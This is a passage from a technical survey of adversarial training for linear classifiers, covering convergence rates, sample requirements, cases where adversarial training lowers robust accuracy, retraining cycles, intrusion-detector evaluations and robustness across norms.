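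For budgets ε below 1/4, the direction changes gradually and is proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε), the same soft-thresholding as in the Gaussian model. Training with ε = 0.1 gives a direction proportional to (0.4, 0.15), and a change of 0.432 then moves A to the boundary. Training therefore maximises the L2 margin that remains after subtracting the attack used in training, which does not always produce the classifier that tolerates the largest possible L∞ attack.

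### Slow convergence

Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent on the robust logistic loss converges to this direction for any constant step size, provided the data are robustly separable. After t steps, the distance from the final direction is at most a constant times ln ln t / ln t. This rate cannot be improved in general, because in the example with A and B the distance divided by ln ln t / ln t tends to 1.

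This is extremely slow. Taken at face value, the formula gives a distance of 0.28 after a thousand steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.15 after a billion. A distance of 0.01 would take around 10²⁸⁰ steps.

The second weight, w₂, causes this. B still has 1/4 left in its second feature after the attack, so raising w₂ always lowers B's loss a little, and w₂ never stops growing. It grows only about as fast as the logarithm of w₁, so its share of the total shrinks, but very slowly.

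The delay does little harm in this case. A distance of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 11°, and the robust margin at that angle is within 2% of its maximum. The slow change of direction matters more to someone comparing the final weights of two training methods, because both runs may be unfinished.

Li and colleagues proved convergence to the same direction in 2020, but under much narrower conditions. As Feng and Paudice describe that result, it requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. For a 28 × 28 image, ignoring constants, the step size would have to be below a trillionth. The convergence rate in the 2020 result was also slower, at 1/√(ln t). The newer theorem matters mainly because it covers step sizes that people use.

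### A loss that keeps rising

The direction can converge even if the loss does not fall at every step. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large constant step size can make the loss rise and fall at first, but Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that it eventually falls at every step. They also showed that a step size proportional to the planned number of steps, T, can reduce the loss to roughly 1/T², whereas a small fixed step size gives roughly 1/T.

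Feng and Paudice prove that L∞ training lacks both properties. For any budget ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, they construct a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε. This holds for every constant step size. If training on that dataset continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

This happens because the corner in ‖w‖₁ makes the weights of weak features fluctuate around zero. Each weight has little effect alone, but many moving together can outweigh the progress on the useful feature.

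A small case shows the effect. Take one training example with label +1, whose first feature is 2 and whose other twenty features are 0.01. The budget is 0.5, the step size is 0.01 and all the weights start at zero. The robust scores after the first four steps are:

| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.0174 | −0.0024 | 0.002 |
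| 3 | 0.0249 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.0323 | −0.0022 | 0.026 |

The first weight grows steadily, but the score falls at steps 2 and 4, so the loss rises there. The loss can therefore rise even with a tiny step size, as used here.

The theorem's dataset is also a single example, with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ very small ones. Even with a budget close to 2, the smallest version has about 19 million features, and a budget of 0.5 requires 4.4 billion. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but it doesn't show that training on an ordinary dataset will stall. For any fixed robustly separable dataset, the loss tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t, with a constant that depends on the data. The projected method of Ribeiro and colleagues sets weak weights exactly to zero, so it should avoid this oscillation.

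Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one example or a small batch at a time. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses it for L2 attacks on two Gaussian classes. As the number of features grows, the robust loss during training approaches a curve given by a system of differential equations. The analysis uses a new example at every step, so there is no fixed training set for the classifier to separate.

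Sabelli also studies least-squares regression under attack, with inputs from a single Gaussian class. No constant step size guarantees that the weights get closer to the optimum at every step, although a suitable one does in ordinary least squares without noise. This may be because noiseless least squares fits every example exactly at the optimum, so the steps vanish there, whereas under attack every example keeps some error and continues to move the weights. The result resembles the rising loss in L∞ classification, but the loss function, norm and measure of progress are different, so it does not show that L2 classification has the same problem.

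### How many examples robustness needs

These results describe fitting the training set. A classifier with a large robust margin on that set may still fail on new inputs. In 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can require many more examples than clean accuracy does.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" studies two Gaussian classes with d features. Each feature's mean has size about 1 on average, and its noise has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4), which can be much larger than the mean when d is large. The classifier's weights are the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples, and one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For an L∞ budget ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a robust error of 1% takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

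The Gaussian accuracy formulas show where the extra examples go. Suppose there are a million features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 15, and the budget is 0.25. The approximate accuracies are:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.9 | over 99.99% | 67% |
| 12 | 3.5 | over 99.99% | 95% |
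| 16 | 3.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

With one example, the weights are almost entirely noise. On clean inputs this noise mostly cancels out over a million features, and each feature still adds 1 to the mean score. Under an L∞ attack the noise doesn't cancel, because the attacker shifts every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.25 × 12 = 3 per feature, three times what the signal adds. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights until the attack takes away less than 1 per feature.

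A better training method would still need most of these extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm produces a classifier whose expected robust error is close to one half. The proof assumes that the class means are random and that the learner has no prior knowledge of them. Less noise, or prior knowledge of which features matter, would reduce the number of examples needed.

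If every mean has size 1 and the budget is below 1, the best classifier for clean inputs is also the most robust one. Robustness is hard here because the learner has too little data to find that classifier, not because clean and robust accuracy conflict.

When every feature is +1 or −1, robustness requires more training data partly because the classifier is linear. Schmidt and colleagues study such data, where each feature is slightly more likely to be +1 in one class than in the other. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, while linear classifiers need many more for L∞ robustness. But if the classifier first replaces every feature with its sign, changes of less than 1 per feature have no effect, and one example is enough for robustness too. A defender with nearly binary data, such as black and white images, may gain more from this step than from adversarial training. Adding a similar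 thresholding layer to neural networks greatly reduced the number of digit images they needed for robustness, but made no clear difference on colour photographs.

A theorem published in the same year, in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, appears to contradict the need for more data. It concerns the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is, defined as the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is three for lines in a plane and d + 1 for linear classifiers with d features.

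Cullina and colleagues define an adversarial VC dimension. They count a classifier as wrong on a point if an attacker can make it wrong, and take the largest number of points on which every pattern of right and wrong answers is achievable. For linear classifiers, this number is still d + 1 under any L∞, L2 or L1 budget. A linear classifier is right on a point under attack when the point is more than ε from the boundary on the correct side. Once w is scaled to have a dual norm of 1, these signed distances are linear in w and b, just as ordinary scores are, so the attack gives linear classifiers no extra flexibility.

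It follows that a training set of size

C · (d log(d/a) + log(1/p)) / a²

is large enough to come within a of the best linear classifier's robust error with probability 1 − p, where C is a constant. The bound has the same form with and without an attacker.

The two results are compatible because the VC bound must hold for every possible distribution of the data, including very difficult ones, while the other result concerns particular data. The bound therefore grows at least in proportion to d. In the million-feature example, it is in the millions of examples, while one example is enough for clean accuracy and about a dozen are enough for robust accuracy. An attacker can multiply the number of examples needed for particular data many times and still leave it far below the worst case.

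The VC result also offers limited reassurance because it compares the learner with the best linear classifier, which may itself have poor robust accuracy. It also assumes that training minimises the number of robust errors on the training set. Cullina and colleagues note that nobody can do this efficiently, which is why adversarial training uses a smooth loss.

### When adversarial training raises robust error

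Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can yield lower robust accuracy than ordinary training on the same data, even when the attack in training matches the attack at test time.

Their theorem concerns linear classifiers without an offset, under these conditions:

- The first feature is r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones, without noise.
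- The other d − 1 features are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and have nothing to do with the label.
- The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes.
- There are fewer than d − 1 training examples, and training reaches the largest robust margin.

The ideal classifier uses only the first feature and withstands every allowed attack. Ordinary training does not find it, because with so few examples the noise features can also separate the training set by chance. If γ is the largest margin the noise features achieve on their own, then in the maximum-margin solution the ratio of the first feature's weight to the length of the noise weight vector is r/2 to γ.

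Adversarial training with budget ε shrinks the first feature's contribution to r/2 − ε but leaves the noise features alone, so the ratio becomes r/2 − ε to γ. The training makes the classifier rely less on the only useful feature and more on noise that it has memorised. For a test budget ε′, the robust accuracy is

Φ((r/2 − ε′)(r/2 − ε) / (σγ))

This falls as the training budget ε rises, whatever the test budget. Setting ε′ to zero gives the clean accuracy, which falls too.

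In their main simulations, Clarysse and colleagues used 1,000 features, 50 training examples, σ = 1, r = 12 and a test budget of 4. They trained for up to ten million passes through the data because the direction converges slowly. For these sizes, γ is typically about √(999/50), or 4.5. The table applies the formula to these settings and to a harder case they also simulated, with r = 6 and a test budget of 2.5.

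| Setting | Training budget | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 12, test budget 4 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| r = 12, test budget 4 | 2 | almost 0 | 3.7% |
| r = 12, test budget 4 | 4 | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| r = 6, test budget 2.5 | 0 | 2.2% | 36.9% |
| r = 6, test budget 2.5 | 1 | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| r = 6, test budget 2.5 | 2.5 | 36.9% | 47.8% |

In the easier case, training with the same budget as the attack raises robust error from 0.4% to 18.5%. The simulated gaps between adversarial and ordinary training closely followed the theorem's lower bound.

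According to Clarysse and colleagues, the harm arises because adversarial training raises clean error by more than it reduces susceptibility, the rate at which the attack changes predictions. The formula's results fit this explanation in the harder case, where clean error rises by 35 points and robust error by only 11. In the easier case, clean error hardly changes and the attack overturns many more correct predictions than before, so adversarial training can make a classifier more susceptible to the attack used in training.

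Adversarial training does the most harm when the training set is small but not tiny. With 10,000 features, r = 12, a training budget of 4.5 and a test budget of 4, the formula gives a gap in robust error between adversarial and ordinary training of about 22 percentage points for 50 examples, 29 for 200 and 25 for 500. With very few examples, ordinary training also fails to find the useful feature, so adversarial training adds less error.

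The harm depends on the direction of the attack. An L2 budget would leave the maximum-margin direction unchanged and do no harm. Clarysse and colleagues extend the theorem to L1 budgets below r/2, because an L1 attacker perturbs only the feature with the largest weight, which here is the useful one. They do not extend it to L∞ attacks, which would also penalise the weights on the noise.

They also tested neural networks on photographs, using attacks that target the object. The Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The model must tell the two kinds apart, and the attacker may brighten or darken only the bird, by up to 0.3. With 20 training images and early stopping, robust error averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered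 it with more. The same reversal occurred when the attack blurred the bird, and when it covered part of a small photograph with a black square.

These networks are not linear, and a difference of 4.4 points with 20 training images is modest. But the pattern recurs across several attacks and datasets, so it does not seem peculiar to the theorem's artificial data. In the experiments with black squares, searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training raised the robust error, as the theory suggests, because a stronger training attack hides more of the information that the model needs.

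The theorem requires fewer than d − 1 examples, which guarantees that the noise features can separate the training set on their own. But once there are well over twice as many examples as features, random noise almost never separates the classes, and any weight on it lowers the smallest score. Ordinary and adversarial training then both converge to the ideal classifier, for any training budget below r/2. The linear model therefore explains why the harm disappears as data accumulate, but not why adversarial training beat ordinary training on the larger sets of bird photographs.

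## Training on examples made for an earlier model

Researchers use the name adversarial training for three procedures, which differ in when the defender computes the perturbations:

- Training on fixed adversarial examples: the defender attacks an existing model once and fits a new model to the perturbed inputs, with or without the originals.
- Repeated retraining: the defender attacks the new model too, fits another one, and continues for several rounds. Some versions keep the examples from every round, and others keep only the latest.
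- Exact adversarial training: the defender minimises the robust loss, which judges every candidate set of weights by the perturbation that is worst for those weights.

After exact training, the final loss is the worst-case loss on the training set, so no allowed attack on those examples can do more damage. Training on fixed examples doesn't guarantee this, because each one is only one of the perturbations the budget allows. The loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss and may be far below it, so training reduces only a lower bound on the damage, and an attacker can still do much more. Repeated retraining can reduce an upper bound if the defender keeps every example, but it may cycle without converging if the defender keeps only the latest.

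### Fixed examples in the 101-feature case

In the earlier Gaussian example, one strong feature has a mean of 2, a hundred weak features have means of 0.2, and the L∞ budget is 0.3. All the ordinary classifier's weights are positive, so the strongest attack lowers every feature of a positive input by 0.3 and raises every feature of a negative one by the same amount. In the perturbed copies, the strong feature's mean is 1.7 and each weak feature's mean is −0.1, so the weak features now point to the wrong class.

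Suppose the defender fits a linear discriminant to these copies alone. This method sets the weights from the gap between the class averages and corrects for any variation that features share within a class. The features here share none, so the weights are proportional to the new means, 1.7 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each weak one. The weights on the weak features therefore have the wrong sign for the original data. The classifier's accuracy on the perturbed copies is Φ(√(1.7² + 100 × 0.1²)) = Φ(1.97), or 97.6%.

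A fresh attack on this classifier lowers the strong feature of a positive input by 0.3, as before, but raises the weak features, to means of 0.5. Their weights are −0.1, so the mean score is 1.7 × 1.7 − 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −2.11. Dividing this by the length of the weight vector gives −1.07, so robust accuracy is Φ(−1.07), or 14.2%, compared with 69% for the undefended classifier. Clean accuracy also falls, to 76.1%, because the weak features of an unaltered input indicate the correct class but the classifier gives them negative weights.

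The result is very different if the defender trains on equal numbers of clean and perturbed copies. The average of the two means is 1.85 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. Using these averages directly as weights would give a robust accuracy of 91.6%. But the discriminant also takes account of the fact that the two copies of an input differ by 0.3 in every feature at once, which acts like noise shared by all the features. The attack moves the sum of the weak features by 30, three times the natural standard deviation of that sum, so the sum is now a poor guide to the class. Correcting for the shared noise lowers every weight by

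0.15² × (1.85 + 100 × 0.05) / (1 + 101 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.047

This leaves a weight of 1.803 on the strong feature and only 0.003 on each weak one, which is almost the soft-thresholded classifier.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the fixed examples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 99.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Fixed examples only | 76.1% | 97.6% | 14.2% |
| Clean inputs and fixed examples | 97.9% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
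| Exact adversarial training | 97.7% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The last two columns match for the mixed training set because all the new weights are still positive. The strongest attack on the new classifier is therefore the same perturbation the defender trained on.

This is partly luck, because at a budget of 0.4 the same procedure gives the weak features slightly negative weights, which changes the strongest attack. The classifier gets 96.0% of the fixed examples right but only 86.8% of freshly attacked inputs, compared with 94.5% for exact training. Mixing in clean copies is still much better than doing nothing, which would leave robust accuracy at 38.9%. But the defender can't tell from the 96.0% how large the shortfall is.

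One round of training on fixed adversarial examples can help, as an experiment with real data showed. *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (2020) describes an SVM trained on its original training set plus copies of part of it perturbed with FGSM. New attacks on this SVM changed the inputs more than attacks on the original SVM had, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

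### Retraining in circles

Attacking the new classifier and retraining does not converge in the 101-feature example if the defender keeps only the latest perturbed copies. The second attack gives the weak features means of 0.5, so the next classifier has a weight of 1.7 on the strong feature and 0.5 on each weak one. It correctly classifies nearly all of its training examples and 99.4% of clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is only 34.5%. Attacking this classifier moves the weak means back to −0.1, and retraining then produces the previous classifier, with 14.2% robust accuracy. Further rounds alternate between these two classifiers, both of which are less robust than the ordinary one.

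In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove that this can happen in general. They treat training as a game in which an attacker tries to raise the loss and a defender tries to lower it. In each round, the attacker chooses the perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights, and then the defender fits a linear SVM to only the perturbed data. The SVM has no offset, and its weights are penalized by their squared length. The features are independent within each class and have opposite means in the two classes.

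The first theorem covers every feature whose mean is no larger than the attacker's budget. If such a feature's weight is positive after one round of training, it is zero or negative after the next, and a negative weight likewise becomes zero or positive. The attacker can always push the feature's mean past zero, so a defender who trains on the perturbed data must change the weight's sign.

Weights that alternate in sign could still converge by shrinking towards zero. A further theorem rules this out for data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that is sometimes wrong and many weak ones. The weights never converge if the budget is more than twice every weak feature's mean, the variances are bounded, and both the number of weak features and the penalty are large enough. Under the first condition, the attack reverses the sign of a weak feature's mean and leaves it farther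 from zero, so the feature is more useful with its sign reversed than it was before the attack. The 101-feature example cycles even though its budget of 0.3 is less than twice the weak features' mean of 0.2, which suggests that the condition is stronger than necessary.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the game always has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that every equilibrium has the same weights. In one such equilibrium, the attacker shifts each feature that has a large mean by the full budget, but shifts the others only far enough to bring their means to zero. The defender's best reply gives those other features zero weight, so they can't affect the score and the attacker gains nothing by moving them farther.

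In the 101-feature example, the equilibrium attack moves the strong feature by 0.3 and each weak feature by 0.2. A linear discriminant fitted to the resulting examples has weights proportional to 1.7 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak ones, which is the soft-thresholded classifier. The right fixed examples can therefore produce a robust classifier even without clean copies. But a strong attack on the ordinary classifier would not produce those examples, and finding them requires knowing which features to drop.

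Balcan and colleagues prove that, for the same kind of data, exact adversarial training also gives zero weight to every feature whose mean is within the budget. It avoids the cycle because the defender must account for the attack that would follow if the weak weights were reversed.

One experiment compared alternating training with exact training on artificial data that had one strong feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features. The weak features had means and standard deviations of 0.01, and the budget was 0.02. Alternating training gave 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Exact training gave 70% for both, which is what the strong feature achieves alone. On images of handwritten 0s and 1s with a budget of 64/255, about 0.25, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% for exact training and 20% for alternating training.

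The usual practice is to alternate between attacking the current weights and adjusting them. Its poor results here depend on how far the defender adjusts the weights before attacking again. In the digit experiment, Balcan and colleagues took five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. The alternating method's accuracy was about 10% lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20% lower with three.

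They call the single-step result surprising, but the formulas explain it. The gradient of ε‖w‖₁ with respect to a nonzero weight is ε times the weight's sign. A fixed perturbation computed for the current weights contributes the same term to the gradient, so the first step after each attack is the same in both methods. From the second step on, the alternating method uses a perturbation that may no longer be the worst for the current weights. Ordinary adversarial training recomputes the attack at every step, so it is a version of the exact method. The cycling theorem concerns a defender who refits the model completely between attacks.

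### Keeping every example

A defender who does want to refit completely can avoid these cycles by never discarding an example. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, propose the following procedure, in which only malicious inputs face attack:

1. Train the classifier on the original data and all the adversarial examples collected so far.
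2. Attack the new classifier from each original malicious input.
3. Add any attacked input that is not already in the training set, labelled malicious.
4. Repeat until an attack on every malicious input produces nothing new.

When the procedure stops, the training set contains the current best attack on each malicious input, so the total training loss includes the loss on all those attacks. It also includes the loss on older examples, which can't be negative. The final training loss is therefore an upper bound on the final classifier's worst-case loss on the training inputs, although a loose one, since many old examples may add to the loss.

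The certificate holds only if every added example counts at full weight. Suppose a spam message has ten collected versions, and the current classifier has a loss of 3 on one of them and 0 on the others. The total is 3, which matches the loss the attacker can cause. If the defender gives each version a tenth of the weight, to stop spam from dominating the training set, the total falls to 0.3 and no longer bounds that loss. Li and colleagues warn that removing or reweighting examples loses the guarantee.

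The certificate also holds only if the procedure stops and the attack is optimal. The procedure always stops if the inputs can take only finitely many values. With an L∞ budget and a linear classifier, it also stops for continuous inputs, because the strongest perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, which have finitely many patterns. In practice it took between 5 and 20 rounds. For more complicated models, the attack search may miss the best attack, which a real attacker may find. Li and colleagues prove a weaker, probabilistic bound for a search that restarts from many random points.

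On both classes of the 101-feature example, with a linear discriminant as the learner, this procedure stops after one round at a budget of 0.3, because the training set already contains the attack on the new classifier. At a budget of 0.4, it takes a second round, which adds examples with raised weak features. The weak weights become slightly positive again, the next attack adds no new examples, and robust accuracy rises from 86.8% to 91.7%. This is below the 94.5% from exact training, because the classifier also has to fit examples that are no longer the strongest attack on it.

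Li and colleagues modelled an attacker who weighs a lower score against a penalty for changing the input, instead of one with a fixed budget. On Enron emails described by 30 binary features, retraining did nearly as well as a method that minimises the adversarial loss directly with integer programming and ran much faster. The direct method can't handle more than about 30 features. With 2,000 word frequencies from Enron and with MNIST digits, retraining made logistic regression and linear SVMs much more accurate under attack when the penalty was small. The accuracy of retrained logistic regression hardly depended on the size of the penalty.

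The comparison with the direct method is more informative because it shows how much worse retraining performs as a result of minimising an upper bound. Retraining performed only slightly worse on this dataset, but 30 features are far fewer than most filters use.

### Twenty rounds against kernel machines

In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) tested SVMs with linear, polynomial and RBF kernels and concluded, much more pessimistically, that retraining is unsuitable for real-time or security-sensitive use. Their main data were two groups of Gaussian points near opposite corners of a hypercube, an L2 distance of ten apart, which an ordinary SVM should separate easily. They also used an intrusion-detection dataset and a dataset of Twitter users.

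Before retraining, they ran PGD with many combinations of step size, number of steps and budget, with budgets up to one standard deviation of each feature. Attacks on the linear and polynomial SVMs became effective at a budget of about 0.1 standard deviations, and attacks on the RBF SVM at about 0.5. The strongest attack caused error rates of 100% on the linear SVM, about 95% on the RBF SVM and 90% on the polynomial SVM. More steps made little difference, which is unsurprising for the linear SVM because one step of the right size is already optimal.

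The retraining experiment used 10,000 training examples, down from 100,000. Each of its 20 rounds consisted of attacking the SVM with a budget of one standard deviation, adding the perturbed inputs to the training set labelled as malicious, and refitting the SVM. The polynomial and RBF SVMs became more robust to the attack but less accurate on clean data. The linear SVM kept its clean accuracy but gained only a little robustness. Attacks developed against the original models still worked on the retrained ones, and strong attacks succeeded on nearly half the examples and took only milliseconds to find.

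Meyers and colleagues report that average clean error rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% clean accuracy they assume when estimating how many attacks would get through. They also describe the increase in computing time as exponential in the abstract but linear over the rounds in the results. Even linear growth in the time per round requires a lot of computation, since every round refits an SVM to a larger training set and the added points tend to increase the number of support vectors, the training points that define the boundary.

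The budget is a bigger problem for their conclusion. They scaled every feature to have a total variance of 1. With two equally common classes, this equals the variance within the classes plus the square of half the gap between the class averages, so half the gap can't exceed 1. An attacker with a budget of 1 can therefore move both class averages to the same point. If both classes have the same spread, no classifier can then do better than guessing. Exact adversarial training of a linear SVM would return zero weights.

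An attacker who may move only malicious inputs has less power, because those inputs must cross the whole gap within the budget. If the points have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and the distance of ten is spread evenly over the features, the gap in each feature after scaling is about 0.9 with 100 features and 1.7 with 10. The attacker could make malicious inputs look entirely benign in the first case but not the second.

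Mislabeled examples may also have caused trouble. Every added example was labeled malicious, which is correct if the attacker started from a malicious input. If any of the attacked inputs came from the benign class, the retraining trained the model on wrong labels.

The experiment shows that retraining can't protect a detector against a budget this large, and that 20 rounds cost much more than the attacks they defend against. It gives little reason to doubt exact adversarial training of linear models, which adds no examples and only one norm to the loss. A fairer test of retraining would use budgets below half the gap and compare the result with exact training on the same data. For kernel SVMs, which have no exact formula, *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021) puts an approximation of the worst perturbation into a convex training problem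 instead of collecting examples.

### "Seen" and "unseen" attacks on intrusion detectors

Intrusion detectors classify network traffic as normal or as some kind of attack. Several studies train them on adversarial examples and report results on "seen" and "unseen" attacks. These terms usually refer only to the algorithm that produced the examples, although they suggest a test against an adversary who responds to the defence.

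Haroon and Ali (2022), in *Adversarial Training Against Adversarial Attacks for Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a small neural network on the original traffic and used it to make two sets of adversarial examples, one with FGSM and the other with JSMA, an attack that changes only a few influential features. They then trained logistic regression, an SVM and other models on one set and tested them on both, treating the other set as the unseen attack. Neither attack used the retrained classifiers' weights, so both tests used examples made for an earlier, different model.

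On NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion dataset, training on FGSM examples raised logistic regression's accuracy on such examples from 26.1% to 94.6%. Training on JSMA examples instead lowered its accuracy on FGSM examples from 26.1% to 14.5%, and lowered the SVM's from 19.6% to 15.5%. As in the 101-feature example, training on fixed perturbations left the models less accurate against a different perturbation than they were with no defence.

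Haroon and Ali (2023) had more success a year later in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* by training on examples from three attacks: JSMA, PGD and MIM (a variant of PGD with momentum). They kept FGSM as the unseen attack.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy, before | FGSM examples, before | FGSM examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Logistic regression | 80.5% | 26.1% | 91.2% |
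| NSL-KDD | SVM | 76.6% | 19.6% | 75% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 63.4% | 38.0% | 68% |
| UNSW-NB15 | SVM | 62.0% | 27.7% | 68% |
| CICIDS17 | Logistic regression | 96.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| CICIDS17 | SVM | 80.3% | 70.5% | 80.3% |

The improvement is large, but FGSM closely resembles the PGD and MIM attacks used to make the training examples. All three follow the sign of the gradient, here that of a neural network. The SVM's results on CICIDS17 are even less informative. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, stayed below 0.1, so it was probably assigning nearly everything to the most common class.

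The perturbed inputs also seem to have become easier to classify than clean ones. Haroon and Ali combined four of their retrained models, including logistic regression, into an ensemble that correctly classified 93% of clean NSL-KDD inputs and 98.6% of the FGSM examples. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the 98.6% isn't a measure of robustness. The perturbation depends on the true label and can leave a trace of that label in the features, which a model trained on similar examples learns to recognise. The 101-feature classifier trained only on fixed examples showed the same pattern, with 76.1% accuracy on clean inputs and 97.6% on perturbed ones, and it failed badly under a fresh attack. Nobody attacked the ensemble directly, so it is unknown whether it would fail too.

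*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used the same method to compare fifteen detection models under eight attacks, making the examples on a neural network and transferring them to the other models. An adversarially trained ensemble reduced the attacks' average success rate from 41% to 3%. The ensemble sorts traffic into normal, attack and adversarial, so it is trained explicitly to recognise perturbed inputs. Alatawi rightly limits the claim to transferred attacks, since the 3% was measured on examples prepared on a substitute network and not adapted to the new detector.

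Testing logistic regression and linear SVMs against an adaptive intruder would have taken almost no computation, because the dual-norm formula needs only the retrained weights. The test may overstate how vulnerable a detector is, since real network traffic can't change in every direction the formula allows, but it would show whether the detector had only learned to recognise the old perturbations.

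## Larger attacks and attacks in a different norm

Exact adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss for one budget in one norm, but a real attacker can exceed the budget or choose another norm. For a linear classifier, the weights alone determine how much damage such an attack does.

### A larger budget in the same norm

In the 101-feature example, each unit of L∞ budget lowers the mean signed score by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations. This rate is 7.8 for the ordinary classifier and 1 for the classifier trained at 0.3, which puts all its weight on the strong feature. When the attack doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the trained classifier's robust accuracy falls from 95.5% to 92%, and the ordinary classifier's falls from 69% to 3%.

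The example makes adversarial training look better than it is, because every training budget from 0.2 to 2 gives the same boundary. Training at 0.3 is therefore also the best preparation for an attack of 0.6. Training at 0.1 does much worse, with robust accuracy falling from 98.4% at an attack budget of 0.1 to 85% at 0.3 and 27% at 0.6. It keeps every feature that is still useful after a shift of 0.1, and a larger attack can shift those features far enough to indicate the wrong class.

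Overestimating the attacker can also reduce robust accuracy. Against an attack of size 0.1, the classifier trained at 0.3 has a robust accuracy of 97.1%, slightly below the ordinary classifier's 98.0%. It does better only when the attack exceeds about 0.12.

### What carries over to another norm

The L∞ size of a perturbation is never larger than its L2 size, which is never larger than its L1 size. A classifier that withstands every L∞ perturbation of size 0.25 therefore also withstands every L2 or L1 perturbation of size 0.25. In the other direction, the guarantee shrinks as the number of features, n, grows. Protection against L2 perturbations of size ε covers L∞ perturbations up to ε/√n, and protection against L1 perturbations of size ε covers L∞ perturbations up to ε/n.

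These inequalities hold for any classifier, but they guarantee little. On a 28 × 28 image, an L∞ perturbation of 0.25 can have an L2 length of 7, but L∞ protection at 0.25 guarantees nothing against L2 perturbations longer than 0.25. For L2 budgets between 0.25 and 7, neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) concentrates on budgets of this kind. For ordinarily trained networks, at the budgets it used, no adversarial example from the L1 attack lay within the L∞ budget, or vice versa.

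For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much protection carries over. The smallest budget that brings an input to the boundary is its signed score divided by the dual norm of the weights, so the ratio between two such budgets is the same for every input:

- L2 budget / L∞ budget = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂
- L1 budget / L∞ budget = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖∞

If all n weights have the same magnitude, the ratios are √n and n. Protection against L∞ perturbations up to 0.25 on a 784-pixel image would then also cover L2 perturbations up to 7 and L1 perturbations up to 196. If only one weight is nonzero, both ratios are 1, the smallest value the inequalities allow.

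L∞ training increases the L∞ budget that a classifier withstands, but it also concentrates the weights on fewer features, which lowers the ratios of the L2 and L1 budgets to the L∞ budget. In the 101-feature example, an attacker needs a budget of 0.36 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 or 4 in L1 to move an input from its class mean to the ordinary classifier's boundary. For the classifier trained at 0.3, the attacker needs a budget of 2 in all three norms. Training has raised the L∞ budget more than fivefold, lowered the L2 budget by about 30% and halved the L1 budget.

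The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers under different attacks. The last is the classifier discussed earlier, which was trained against L1 attacks of size 1.5.

| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.6 | L2, 2 | L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 69.0% | 3.3% | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| L∞-trained at 0.1 | 99.7% | 85.0% | 26.6% | 75.8% | 82.4% |
| L∞-trained at 0.3 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
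| L1-trained at 1.5 | 99.2% | 28.8% | almost 0% | 66.5% | 97.4% |

An L2 or L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature's mean to zero. The classifier trained at 0.3 uses only that feature, so it can then only guess. The ordinary classifier can still use the weak features, which take a large perturbation to change in these norms. Adversarial training has therefore made the classifier less robust to L2 and L1 attacks. Training against L1 attacks instead makes the classifier rely more on the weak features, which leaves it vulnerable to an L∞ attacker, who can shift them all at once.

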